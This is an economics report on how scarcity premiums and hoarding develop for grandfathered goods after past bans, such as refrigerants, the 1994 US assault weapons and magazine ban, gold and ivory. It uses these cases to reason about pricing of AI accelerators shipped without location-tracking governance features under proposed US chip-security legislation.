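# Prices and hoarding of grandfathered goods after past bans, and what they predict for AI chips without governance features

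## What a grandfathered good is, and why AI chips raise the question

A grandfathered good is a unit of a product that stays legal to own, and usually to sell, because it dates from before a restriction took effect. The cut-off date separates exempt old units from restricted new ones. Governments grant these exemptions because a few manufacturers are easier to police than millions of owners, and because confiscating lawfully bought goods is expensive and loses votes. The name comes from voting laws in the American South around 1900, which excused a man from literacy tests if he or an ancestor had the right to vote on a certain date in the 1860s.

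Suppose a state stops the manufacture and import of petrol leaf blowers on January 1, but lets residents keep, use and resell the ones they have. Before the ban, a used blower in good condition sold for $120 both there and in the state next door. Four years later, a blower in the same condition sells for $180 in the state with the ban and $135 next door. The extra $45 is the scarcity premium, the part of an old unit's price that exists only because new units are banned or restricted. Someone who expected this might have filled a garage with blowers in December. This report calls that hoarding, which means holding units one does not need now in order to use or sell them later.

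Real cut-off dates are less tidy. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons and large-capacity magazines (those holding more than ten rounds) used two tests. A rifle was exempt if someone lawfully possessed it on September 13, 1994, while a magazine was exempt if it was made by that day, according to the federal firearms bureau's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons And Large Capacity Ammunition Feeding Devices (SAWs and LCAFDs)*. The ban was also set to expire after ten years, so buyers who paid extra for old magazines were paying for a scarcity that might not last. Cut-off dates can also move. A 1992 rule gave American makers of most ozone-depleting chemicals until January 1, 2000 to stop production. In December 1993, the Environmental Protection Agency moved the deadline up to the end of 1995, according to its *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*, which left buyers about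 two years to adjust.

### Three kinds of restriction

The simplest kind bans new production but lets owners resell what already exists. The 1994 law treated assault weapons and magazines this way. Federal law has done the same for machine guns since May 1986, so civilians may own and transfer only those lawfully registered by then. A production ban on R-12, the refrigerant in older car air conditioners, took effect at the end of 1995, and EPA does not count imports of used or recycled material as consumption. Production quotas for R-22, a refrigerant common in home air conditioners, shrank gradually and reached zero in 2020.

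A sales ban also stops or limits trade in old units. Ivory is the main example. After an international ban on commercial trade took effect in 1990, the United States, China and the United Kingdom later restricted sales inside their own markets, including sales of old carvings. An owner may therefore hold something very scarce but have no lawful way to sell it.

The remaining kind is a standard for new units. Factories keep producing, but units made from the cut-off date on must meet a requirement that doesn't apply to older ones. Trucks are the example here. The diesel exhaust limits that the US tightened in 2007 and 2010 applied to new engines, and older trucks stayed legal to drive and sell under federal law. Under a standard, only the version without the required equipment becomes scarce. Its price depends on how much buyers dislike that equipment and on how much better the new models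 are in other ways.

### How to measure a scarcity premium

In the leaf blower example the price rose by $60, or 50 percent, and a newspaper might well report that the ban had raised prices by half. But $15 of that rise happened next door as well, where there was no ban. The right measure compares the restricted good with a similar unrestricted one, before and after:

premium = (p₁ ÷ c₁) ÷ (p₀ ÷ c₀) − 1

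Here p is the price of the exempt unit, c is the price of the comparable good, and the subscripts mark the dates before (0) and after (1) the restriction. For the blowers this gives (180 ÷ 135) ÷ (120 ÷ 120) − 1, or one third. General inflation cancels out of the ratio because both prices on a given date are in that date's dollars. Premiums stated in dollars and tracked over several years need adjusting for inflation, as do the prices of goods that have no decent comparison.

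The hard part of measuring the premium is choosing what to compare the price with. Battery-powered blowers would be a poor comparison because the ban sends buyers to them and may push up their price, which would make the premium look smaller than it is. When a good improves quickly, its price can fall even though it carries a scarcity premium. In an invented example, an accelerator bought for $30,000 sells two years later for $12,000, while the same model with a tracking feature sells for $11,000. The scarcity premium is 9 percent, but that $1,000 is far too little to make up for the $18,000 the owner lost by holding the chip.

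There are also several kinds of price, and they diverge at the times of most interest. Asking prices are what sellers hope to get, and a survey of them tends to be too high because reasonably priced units sell and leave the listings while overpriced ones stay up. Dealer quotes are closer to the market, but dealers buy at one price and sell at another, and they may quote for goods they don't have in stock. Completed sales are the best evidence and the hardest to get. Private sellers rarely publish them, auctions attract the finest specimens, and illegal trades leave few records. Just before a cut-off date, asking prices can double within days while few units sell, and a price series that switches from one kind of price to another will show jumps that never happened.

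### What an accelerator is, and what governance features would do

An accelerator is a chip designed for the computations that train and run AI models, mostly multiplications of large matrices. The most common kind is the data-center GPU, a descendant of the graphics processor, and Nvidia is the dominant seller. The US restricts exports of the most capable accelerators to China and some other countries, but smugglers get around the restrictions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

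Governance features are functions in a chip or its firmware that help enforce rules on it. Some proposed features would report how owners use their chips or limit what the chips can do without a license. Location verification is the closest to being used in practice. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away, or about 100 if the signal travels through optical fiber. Someone trying to cheat can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it appear closer without a second device that holds the key and is near the server.

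Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to detect that a server meant for Malaysia is in Shanghai, but not to tell neighboring data centers apart. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is renting it over the internet.

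### What is shipping by December 2026

The feature in widest use is Fleet Intelligence, a software tool Nvidia introduced in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it as opt-in software that lets data-center operators monitor power use and temperature and could also show a GPU's location. The software estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

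On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPU capacity) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that the Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of chip models, and no total fleet size to compare with the 100,000.

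Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its own identity. Nvidia says only its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support this, so older accelerators cannot fully join the scheme, whatever software their owners install. But a Blackwell chip that shipped in 2025 without tracking could gain it in 2027 through a software installation, which is not possible for a rifle magazine. A pre-feature accelerator, one shipped before governance features were required, may therefore gain those features later, and its shipping date alone does not determine whether it will.

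### What is proposed in law, and whether it reaches chips already sold

No US statute requires governance features yet. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported. Supporters then began trying to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it, along with two other chip bills, according to Faisal. The combined text had not appeared by December 4.

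The feasibility of tracking was in dispute for most of that time. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking.

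The most recent full wording in public is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, submitted to the House defense bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-center accelerators abroad. Location checks by timed signal would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits or a reliable company's attestation that every unit is accounted for. The amendment also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to hardware. Huizenga's earlier amendment, an August 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee (2025) website, was stricter because it required every mechanism to permit location verification before a chip could be exported.

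The timetable has loosened too. Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original bill allowed 180 days for the main requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also calculated that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. If the bill becomes law this winter, there would be one cut-off around the end of 2027 and possibly another around the end of 2030, and anyone who wants to buy early would know about both well in advance.

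For chips already sold, the June text contains no exemption by date of manufacture. Its duties apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country, which in US export law means a change of end user or end use. Three identical accelerators from 2023 could therefore be treated differently. If the first is in Ohio, the text would not cover it, because it excludes all chips inside the United States, including new ones. If the second is in Malaysia and stays with its present owner, the owner would not have to add anything, although Commerce could check the chip's location and keep a record of it. If the third is also in Malaysia and its owner sells it to another firm there, that sale is a transfer, so the chip would then need a security mechanism, perhaps no more than a regular inspection.

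The proposal's grandfathering is weaker than what American gun owners had in 1994, when the exemption passed to the buyer along with the magazine. A chip abroad would lose its exemption at its first resale. At home there would be no restriction to be exempt from, so there would be no reason for a legal scarcity to develop. The proposal mostly resembles a standard for new units, though overseas it also partly resembles the sales ban for old units.

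Another measure already applies to installed chips. In November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule on remote access (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*), which restricts what owners may do with chips they bought years ago but requires no feature in the chip. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), overseas data centers now need a US license if they supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, and those already over the limit have until February 17, 2027. One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Both measures make any premium harder to measure, because an accelerator's high price in Shenzhen may come entirely from the export ban rather than from the lack of a tracking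 feature.

Some buyers would nonetheless pay extra for an accelerator that cannot report its location. These would include smugglers and perhaps lawful owners who distrust remote monitoring or fear that stricter rules will follow. Whether their demand creates a scarcity premium for accelerators made before the feature, and whether anyone hoards the chips to profit from it, depends on how many exist and whether their price can rise faster than the cost of holding them.

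## How the price of a closed stock is set

Anyone who stores a good instead of selling it gives up money now for money later. The stored unit earns no interest, takes up space, may spoil or go out of date, and may lose its legal status. People who have no use for the good will therefore store it only if they expect its price to rise enough to cover these costs. The same reasoning applies to wheat in a silo, ore in a mine, and a closed stock, meaning one that no new production can add to.

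### The holding condition

McLaren (1992), in *Speculation on Primary Commodities*, gives a compact version of the condition. In slightly simpler notation it is:

p₀ + k ≥ (1 − δ) × E[p₁] ÷ (1 + r)

Here p₀ is today's price, k is the cost of storing one unit for a year, δ is the share that spoils, r is the interest rate and E[p₁] is the price people expect next year. The left side is the cost of a stored unit, and the right side is the expected revenue from it in today's money. If the right side were larger, traders would buy the good until today's price rose enough to close the gap. If the left side is larger, nobody stores the good for resale. The two sides must therefore be equal whenever speculators hold stocks.

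Suppose a unit costs $100, storage costs $2 a year, interest is 6 percent and 1 percent of the stock spoils. Next year's price must then be about $109.20. If there is also a 3 percent chance each year that the government withdraws the exemption and leaves the unit worthless, the price must reach about $112.60 in the years when that doesn't happen. Roughly, then:

yearly price growth = interest + storage + aging + legal risk

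Growth here means the growth people expect for as long as the exemption lasts. The four costs in this example add up to 12 percent, though the exact figure is slightly higher because they compound.

The condition assumes many competing holders. McLaren found that a few large holders store less in total, because each one raises the price when it buys and lowers it when it sells. After the same run of good harvests, two large speculators would together hold two-thirds of what a competitive market would, and ten would hold ten-elevenths. Concentrated ownership of a stockpile is therefore not evidence of extra hoarding.

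The best-known special case comes from the economist Harold Hotelling, who wrote about mines in 1931. Ore in the ground costs nothing to store and doesn't spoil, so interest is the only carrying cost. If extraction is also free, the price of ore should grow at the rate of interest, which economists call Hotelling's rule. The starting price depends on the size of the stock, because only one starting price uses up the stock exactly. As *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold* (Salant and Henderson, 1978) explains, if the price starts too low, buyers will want more ore over the years than the mine contains, and if it starts too high, some ore will never sell.

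The theory of competitive storage developed separately, for crops. *Bubble Troubles* (Bobenrieth, Bobenrieth and Wright, 2014) traces it to Gustafson's 1958 work and points out that the storage model becomes Hotelling's if the harvest fails every year. A ban on production has the same effect as a harvest that fails every year.

Both theories have been hard to reconcile with real prices. Levhari and Pindyck (1979), in *The Pricing of Durable Exhaustible Resources*, noted that many resource prices had declined for decades, or had declined and then recovered, when by Hotelling's rule they should have risen throughout. For crops, Deaton and Laroque (1992), in *On The Behavior of Commodity Prices*, could reproduce the sudden spikes seen in real markets, which occur because stocks can't fall below zero. But their tests rejected the model, because real prices resemble the previous year's more closely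 than the model's prices did. According to Bobenrieth and colleagues, Cafiero and others showed in 2011 that numerical inaccuracy in the tests caused part of the mismatch, and after correcting it they got a good match for seven commodities. The arbitrage logic is probably sound, but the accuracy of a forecast built on it depends on the estimates of stock, demand and future supply.

### The price ceiling set by substitutes

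A price that grows by 12 percent a year doubles about every six years, but it can't do so indefinitely, because users eventually switch to a legal alternative. The price at which they switch depends on what the alternative costs and what it costs to convert to it. Suppose a machine will need ten more units of the old good in its lifetime, the legal substitute costs $5 a unit, and converting the machine costs $150. Conversion adds $15 a unit, so the owner will pay up to $20 a unit for the old good before switching.

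Suppose the old stock will run out in ten years, just as its price reaches $20, and that carrying costs are 12 percent a year. Today's price is then $20 ÷ 1.12¹⁰, or about $6.40, and in five years it will be about $11.35. Nobody should still have a stockpile after the tenth year, because holding a unit would still cost 12 percent a year while its price no longer rose.

If someone then invents a cheaper conversion that lets users switch at $10, today's price falls at once, years before anyone needs the invention. If the stock still lasted ten years, the price would halve, to about $3.20. But a lower price makes users go through the stock faster, so it runs out sooner and the price falls by somewhat less than half. If the stock lasted eight years, today's price would be about $4.

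The ten years are themselves an estimate, and leakage can change them a lot. If the stock is 50 million units and users need 8 million a year, it lasts a little over six years, and with the $20 ceiling a unit is worth about $9.85 today. If smugglers, recyclers and exempt factories supply another 3 million units a year, the stock lasts ten years and the price is back to $6.40. A leak that meets three-eighths of demand has cut today's price by about a third, and it did so without ever ending the shortage. (This leaves out the effect of the price on how much people use.)

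### What happens when people hear of a ban

Suppose factories had been selling the good for $4, and everyone expected that to continue. Then the legislature bans production with immediate effect, when warehouses hold ten years' supply. If the price stayed at $4, anyone could buy a unit and sell it for $20 ten years later, a return of more than 17 percent a year against carrying costs of 12 percent. Traders would therefore bid the price up to $6.40, where the return just covers the carrying costs. So the price jumps by about 60 percent on the news and then grows by 12 percent a year. The jump benefits people who already held the good, while anyone who buys afterward can expect only to cover their costs.

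Most bans, though, come with notice. If factories can make as many units as anyone wants at $4 until the cut-off date, nobody will pay more than $4 before then. Buyers instead stockpile until it stops being profitable. In this example, they stop when the stock will last about 14 years, because a price starting at $4 and growing by 12 percent a year takes that long to reach $20. The price no longer jumps, and warehouses hold four more years' worth of goods than they would without notice. If factories can't keep up with the rush, there is some price jump and some extra stockpiling. A long notice period and spare factory capacity both point to a small premium.

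Nobody can reliably foresee a fall in the price of something held only for resale, because holders who saw it coming would sell now and bring the fall forward. So when the price does fall, holders had misjudged something. There were more old units than they thought, users needed fewer, a substitute got cheaper, or the ban was weaker than it looked.

A hoarder can be wrong in this sense without having been foolish. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the good will sell for $10 in ten years, and a 10 percent chance that it will sell for $110. The average is $20, so $6.40 is a fair price today, but nine times out of ten the buyer will earn about 4.5 percent a year and regret the purchase. Bobenrieth and colleagues prove a more extreme result for a model in which the harvest can fail completely and the price has no upper limit. The price, discounted back to today, is certain to end up close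 to zero eventually, although its expected value at every future date equals today's price. The average stays that high because of very rare and very high prices. This argument is a weaker defense of disappointed hoarders where a good substitute exists, because the substitute limits how high the price can go and so rules out the enormous prices that would have justified the gamble.

### Legal risk

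The holder of a grandfathered good also has to think about what the government will do next. It might confiscate the old units, ban their sale, or lift the ban on new ones. Salant and Henderson studied a similar threat to owners of gold, who knew that governments had vast reserves and might sell some of them at any time. If α is the chance that this happens in the coming year, p is today's price and f is what the price would drop to, then the price must grow in the meantime at this yearly rate:

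growth = [r + α × (1 − f ÷ p)] ÷ (1 − α)

If interest is 6 percent and there is a 5 percent chance each year that the price halves, the price has to grow about 9 percent in the years when it doesn't fall. If it would drop to zero instead of halving, it has to grow about 11.6 percent. These figures assume that holders are indifferent to risk, and cautious holders would demand faster growth.

The threat lowers the price today and makes it rise faster afterward. If the threat grows, the price drops at once and then climbs more steeply than before. Gold behaved much like this between March 1968, when central banks stopped pegging its price, and December 1974, when the US announced its first auction. The price rose faster than the rate of interest for up to eight months at a time, with sharp falls in between. It fell in August 1972 and July 1973 on reports that officials were considering sales.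 No sales followed, and the price later passed its earlier peaks. The match is suggestive but rests on a handful of episodes, and Levhari and Pindyck thought the explanation worked better for short swings in gold than for its long-run price.

A fast-rising price after a ban is therefore ambiguous evidence. If a government might have withdrawn the exemption but never did, part of the owners' return compensated them for a risk that never materialized. Owners of a similar good that was later confiscated would have seen the same steep price rise before losing everything. A study of only the goods that stayed legal will overstate how profitable hoarding was.

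### Durable equipment

A refrigerant is no use to its owner until it goes into a machine, while a truck earns money as its owner waits for the price to rise. Hotelling worked on both kinds of asset, and *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources* (Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha, 2022) shows from his papers that he saw them as parts of one problem. In the autumn of 1924 he finished an article on how machines lose value. He turned to mines the next month, and his notes for a talk that December covered both.

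The price of a machine is the discounted value of the services its owner expects from it. The idea is an old one, and the economist Diewert names Léon Walras, writing in 1874, as one of the first to say that people want capital goods for their future services. Levhari and Pindyck turned it into a holding condition for durable goods:

value of a year's services = interest + loss from wear − rise in price

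All of these are in dollars per unit. The services offset part of the carrying cost, so the owner needs less price growth than the owner of a barrel in a warehouse, and may accept a falling price. The pleasure of owning a good counts as a service too. Salant and Henderson mention people who simply like having gold around, and a gun collector's pleasure in his collection would also count.

The scarcity premium on a machine is therefore the discounted value of its exemption. In the leaf blower example, the exempt blower sold for $45 more because of the ban. If it has three years of life left and buyers discount at 12 percent a year, they must value the exemption at about $19 a year. A year later, with two years left, the premium will be only about $32, although the ban is still in force. The premium also shrinks as a ban nears its expiry date, because buyers will pay only for the years of exemption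 that remain.

Putting such a machine in storage is often a bad idea. If the $180 blower will be scrap after three years, its services must be worth about $75 a year. If it wears out only through use, storing it for a year delays those services and costs the owner about $22 in interest. If it ages as fast in storage as in use, he loses the whole $75, and to break even he would need the value of a blower's yearly services to rise by almost 60 percent in that year. Much of the later calculation for accelerators depends on the difference between these two cases.

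After production stops, the price of the surviving units can rise as others wear out, but Levhari and Pindyck show that it won't follow Hotelling's rule. If 5 percent of the units break each year, and every 1 percent fall in their number raises the value of a year's use by half a percent, then in their framework the price of a working unit grows by about 2.5 percent a year, whatever the interest rate. If units never break and demand doesn't grow, the price would rise only with inflation after the ban.

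### Who sets the premium

The premium on an exempt unit can be far lower than the keenest buyers would pay. Suppose there are 1,000 exempt machines for sale and 300 buyers who would each pay $500 extra for one. The other 700 machines have to go to people who won't pay extra for the exemption. A seller who asks for the extra $500 will lose the sale to another seller, so all the exempt machines sell at the ordinary price, even to the 300 buyers who would have paid more.

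If only 250 exempt machines were left, 50 of the enthusiasts would go without, and competition among them would push the premium to $500. The premium is set by the marginal buyer, the least eager one sellers still need to clear the stock. It can therefore stay at zero for years while units wear out, then rise suddenly.

If people see the shortage coming, the premium appears earlier. Suppose everyone knows that fewer than 300 machines will remain in eight years. At carrying costs of 12 percent a year, the future $500 is worth about $200 today, and speculators will pay up to that for a machine that keeps its value in storage, but nothing extra for one that will be obsolete by then. The count should include only units that buyers can get, because a thousand exempt machines in a country that forbids their export do not lower the premium elsewhere.

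### When stockpiles change the law

*Consequences of Discretion in the Formation of Commodities Policy* (McLaren 1995) drops the assumption, made so far, that the government acts without regard to how much people have stored. In its model, a country exports a crop, and the government can buy some of it to raise the price for the country's farmers. In the first of two periods, speculators decide how much to carry over. In the second, they sell everything, and the government, which couldn't commit itself beforehand, decides whether to buy. The government must pay for what it buys, plus a fixed cost to set up the program.

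The government steps in to prop up the price only when speculators hold a medium-sized stock. If the stock is small, the price is already high and the government would gain little by raising it. If the stock is very large, propping up the price would cost far too much.

Speculators know this, so their expectations affect whether the government supports the price. At some stock levels, either expectation confirms itself. If speculators expect support, they store so much that the price would collapse without it, and the government steps in. If they expect none, they store little, and the government has no reason to act. With larger starting stocks, no firm prediction can be right. Speculators who were sure of support would store so much that the government would give up, while those who were sure of none would store little enough for support to be worthwhile. The outcome then depends on minor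 chance events, such as whether a senator has a cold on the day of the debate.

McLaren points to the coffee market of March 1992, when there was a glut and producers were discussing new export quotas. When a meeting ended without an announcement, prices fell 4.7 percent in a day. They rose 4.7 percent two days later, when a Brazilian planters' association backed talks in principle, and fell 3.2 percent at the end of the month, when Brazil's foreign minister was reported to be resigning. Because these are selected days, they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

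Speculators can also lead a government to support a price it would prefer to leave to the market, by building up a stock whose release would ruin farmers. In the basic version of the model, this can happen only if the price falls more and more steeply as supply grows. If demand has constant elasticity, so that a 1 percent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage, even the two self-confirming outcomes appear to be impossible. A government that could commit itself in advance would not end up supporting the price against its wishes. It might do so by betting on lower prices in the futures market, but McLaren doubts that this would work in practice, because futures contracts seldom run much beyond a year and regulators would object.

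Price supports are not exemptions, so the model applies to grandfathered goods only by analogy. The decision that matters there is whether to leave the exemption alone. A big stockpile may protect it, since taking away something that many people own costs votes and perhaps compensation. In that case hoarding makes the exemption safer, and the safety encourages more hoarding. But a big stockpile may also defeat the purpose of the ban and provoke a stricter law, in which case confidence in the exemption undermines itself. Which of these happens probably depends on who the owners are. Ten million units in ten million homes are hard to take away, while the same number in three warehouses are not. (Kremer and Morcom's model of elephant poaching, which the section on ivory describes, has a similar loop.)

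The trouble in McLaren's model arises because speculators can act faster than legislators, who need months or years to pass a law. Making the cut-off date the day a bill is introduced, instead of the day it takes effect, would remove most of that advantage, but it would also restrict some purchases after they were made.

### What to look for in each case

The cases that follow differ mainly in five quantities.

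| Quantity | How to measure it | Effect on the price of an exempt unit |
|---|---|---|
| Stock relative to demand | Years of use the stock would cover, or exempt units per buyer who wants the exemption | A large stock means a small premium or none |
| Rate of loss | Share of units used up, broken or outdated each year | Losses among other people's units raise the price, while losses in storage make holding more expensive |
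| Substitutes | Price at which users switch, including conversion costs | Sets the ceiling, and a cheaper substitute lowers today's price at once |
| Leakage of new supply | Smuggled, recycled and exempt output as a share of yearly use | Puts off the shortage and lowers today's price |
| Legal risk | Yearly chance that the exemption or the ban itself will end | Lowers today's price and speeds up its growth while the exemption and the ban last |

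## The rush and the glut around the 1994 US ban on assault weapons and large magazines

The 1994 US ban set the same cut-off date for assault weapons and large magazines, but their prices moved differently. Assault rifle prices rose by almost a third between 1993 and 1995, then fell nearly back to their 1993 level by 1996. Large magazines for handguns more than doubled in price, and in 1998 they still cost almost 80 percent more than in 1993. Most of the price evidence comes from Jeffrey Roth, Christopher Koper and their coworkers. The Justice Department funded their research because the law required a study of its effects.

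### What the law banned, exempted and left unregistered

A semiautomatic gun fires one bullet for each pull of the trigger and loads the next one by itself. The law banned only some semiautomatics. It named nine groups of them, including the AR-15 rifle (a civilian version of the army's M-16), the AK-47 and the TEC-9 pistol. It also banned other semiautomatics that had at least two features from a list. For rifles with detachable magazines, the list included folding stocks, protruding pistol grips, bayonet mounts and flash hiders. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), the fullest study of the ban's effects on the market, reports that federal officials had identified 118 banned models and variations by the end of 1997.

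Most of these features have little to do with how a gun fires, so manufacturers could remove a few and keep selling almost the same weapon. Colt sold an AR-15 without the flash hider, threaded barrel and bayonet mount. Intratec, which made the TEC-9, called its legal version the AB-10, for "after ban". An early draft of the law would have banned "substantial substitutes" as well as exact copies, but legislators removed the ban on substitutes to win votes.

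The magazine ban was harder to get around because it applied to capacity itself. New magazines could legally hold no more than ten rounds. The magazine ban also affected far more of the market. About 40 percent of the semiautomatic handgun models on sale before the ban came with a large magazine or had a version that did. Most of those guns stayed legal, and their owners could keep using old magazines in them or in new guns of the same type.

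Nobody registered the exempt guns and magazines. The draft had required registration when exempt guns changed hands, but legislators dropped that too, and dealers didn't have to record magazine sales. As a result, the size of the stock was a guess. Koper and colleagues estimated that there were more than 1.5 million privately owned assault weapons. For magazines, they relied on gun industry sources, who estimated in 1995 that there were at least 25 million in the country. A survey had found about 25 million guns with magazines of ten or more rounds in 1994. Many owners presumably had spare magazines, so the industry estimate may be too low, although the survey also counted guns with ten-round magazines, which the law did not restrict.

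### How the researchers tracked prices

Koper and colleagues took yearly gun prices for the 1990s from the *Blue Book of Gun Values*, a trade guide that publishes national average prices based on gun shows and on reports from dealers and collectors. The guide doesn't cover magazines, so they took those prices from *Shotgun News*, a trade paper in which distributors advertise to gun shops. They recorded eleven distributors' prices from one issue per quarter from April 1992 to December 1998, except for two missing quarters in 1996. This gave them 1,277 advertisements for handgun magazines and 674 for rifle magazines. These are wholesale asking prices, but they were open to any dealer, and shops generally resold within 15 percent of them.

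A simple yearly average of the advertisements would mislead. A magazine for a Glock pistol cost about 50 percent more than a similar one for a Beretta, so the average would rise in any year when distributors happened to advertise more Glock magazines. The researchers dealt with this by regression. In simplified notation, the model for magazines is:

ln(price) = constant + year + gun make + seller + b × ln(rounds)

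The price is adjusted for inflation. "Year", "gun make" and "seller" are numbers the regression estimates for each year, make and seller, and b measures how much buyers pay for extra capacity. With 1994 as the base year, the estimate for handgun magazines in 1998 is 0.20. Since e^0.20 is 1.22, a magazine of the same size, for the same make of gun and from the same seller, cost 22 percent more in 1998 than in 1994. The regression for gun prices works the same way, with the model or maker of the gun in place of the other characteristics.

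The table below converts the yearly coefficients into inflation-adjusted prices, with 1993 set at 100. Because the published coefficients have only two decimal places, the figures may be off by a point or two.

| Year | Assault rifles | Assault pistols | Cheap handguns (not banned) | Large handgun magazines | Large rifle magazines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 102 | 102 | 103 | 121 | 107 |
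| 1993 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 116 | 103 | 98 | 146 | 173 |
| 1995 | 131 | 104 | 96 | 227 | 135 |
| 1996 | 104 | 102 | 90 | 195 | 154 |
| 1997 | 104 | 100 | 88 | 210 | 127 |
| 1998 | 103 | 103 | 91 | 179 | 112 |

### The rush for assault weapons

Yearly averages understate how sharp the rush was. Roth, Koper and colleagues (1997), in *Impact Evaluation of the Public Safety and Recreational Firearms Use Protection Act*, tracked advertised prices by quarter and half-year. In their summary, prices of banned guns and magazines rose upwards of 50 percent while Congress debated the ban. AR-15 rifles and their copies rose more, at least doubling in price in the year before the ban, then fell back nearly to their 1992 level. SWD pistols rose about 47 percent, then lost about 20 percent of their peak price.

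Some rifles that the law never banned, such as the Ruger Mini-14, went through much the same rise and fall. People had apparently bought them because they feared that the final text would include them.

The Blue Book figures show assault rifle prices rising 16 percent in 1994 and another 13 percent in 1995, far less than the doubling of AR-15 prices. Averaging over a year accounts for some of the difference. The later study also included rifles by Calico and Feather, most of which got cheaper through the 1990s without any clear jump around the ban. The guide may also have lagged the market, since its prices peaked in 1995, when advertised prices had already fallen. The quarterly figures are better for measuring how high prices went, but both sources show that the rise didn't last.

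Manufacturers responded to the high prices by making more guns. Roth and Koper (1999), in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, estimated that the makers of five families of assault weapons produced about 91,000 a year between 1989 and 1993 and about 204,000 in 1994, including some legal near-copies. The extra 113,000 guns were more than a normal year's output. Production evidently still fell short of demand, so the rush led to both a price jump and a stockpile.

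Roth and Koper describe dealers, distributors and collectors who had paid high prices for the guns, expecting them to become expensive collectors' items, and who still held them when prices fell sharply within months of the ban. A milder version had happened five years earlier, when imports of several assault rifles surged ahead of a federal import ban. In *Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapons Ban on Gun Markets*, Koper and Roth (2002) concluded that the main lesson was that manufacturers', dealers' and buyers' expectations of a law can change supply and demand both before and after it takes effect.

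### Why the rifle premium disappeared

Overproduction explains why prices fell, but probably not why they fell all the way back to their old level. The ban was due to last ten years, and the surplus covered little more than one year of normal sales. If buyers had wanted only the original rifles, speculators could have expected a shortage later in the decade and kept the price up in the meantime. Existing rifles would have eased that shortage, because they last for decades and can be resold, but they would hardly have met growing demand at the old price.

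Legal near-copies could meet the demand. Production of AR-15-type rifles fell by 51 percent between 1993–94 and 1996–97, while the market absorbed the surplus, then rose by 156 percent by 1999–2000. Factories made more of these rifles in 1999, all of them legal versions, than they had in 1994. The price of the grandfathered rifles hardly moved in those years. Someone who could buy a new rifle without a bayonet mount had little reason to pay much extra for an old rifle with one. The legal substitutes therefore capped the price of the old rifles barely above its level before the ban.

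Foreign rifles added to the supply. Imports of semiautomatic rifles that accept large military magazines, including legal versions of the AK-47, grew from about 19,000 in 1991 to 191,000 in 1993. An embargo on Chinese guns cut imports to 21,000 in 1994, and an executive order stopped them in 1998. Koper and colleagues suspect that these imports also held down the price of American rifles, and point out that domestic production of the near-copies recovered just as the imports ended.

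Assault pistol prices, by contrast, stayed flat after inflation through the decade. None of the yearly changes was statistically significant, and the price was only about 1 percent higher in 1999 than in 1993. Over the same period, the cheap Davis and Lorcin handguns that the researchers used for comparison lost about 15 percent of their price, so the assault pistols gained almost 19 percent relative to them. If the comparison is fair, that gain was a scarcity premium, but anyone who had stored the pistols would have gained little after inflation.

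The comparison may not be entirely fair. Koper and colleagues attribute the falling demand for handguns to the drop in crime, which probably affected the cheapest guns most. They also used manufacturers' list prices for the cheap handguns but the guide's market prices for the banned ones. But the production figures support the idea of a premium. Output of assault pistols and their legal versions fell by 80 percent between 1993–94 and 1996–97, and by another 35 percent by 1999–2000, while total handgun production fell by 47 percent and then 10 percent. Intratec went out of business after 1999. Pistol buyers seem to have cared more than rifle buyers about getting the originals, so the legal versions did less to hold down the originals' price.

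### Magazines for handguns and rifles

Prices of large handgun magazines rose by nearly 50 percent in 1994 and by another 56 percent in 1995. They then fell unevenly, and in 1998 were still nearly 80 percent higher than in 1993. But 1993 prices were unusually low, and the increase from 1992 to 1998 was about 48 percent.

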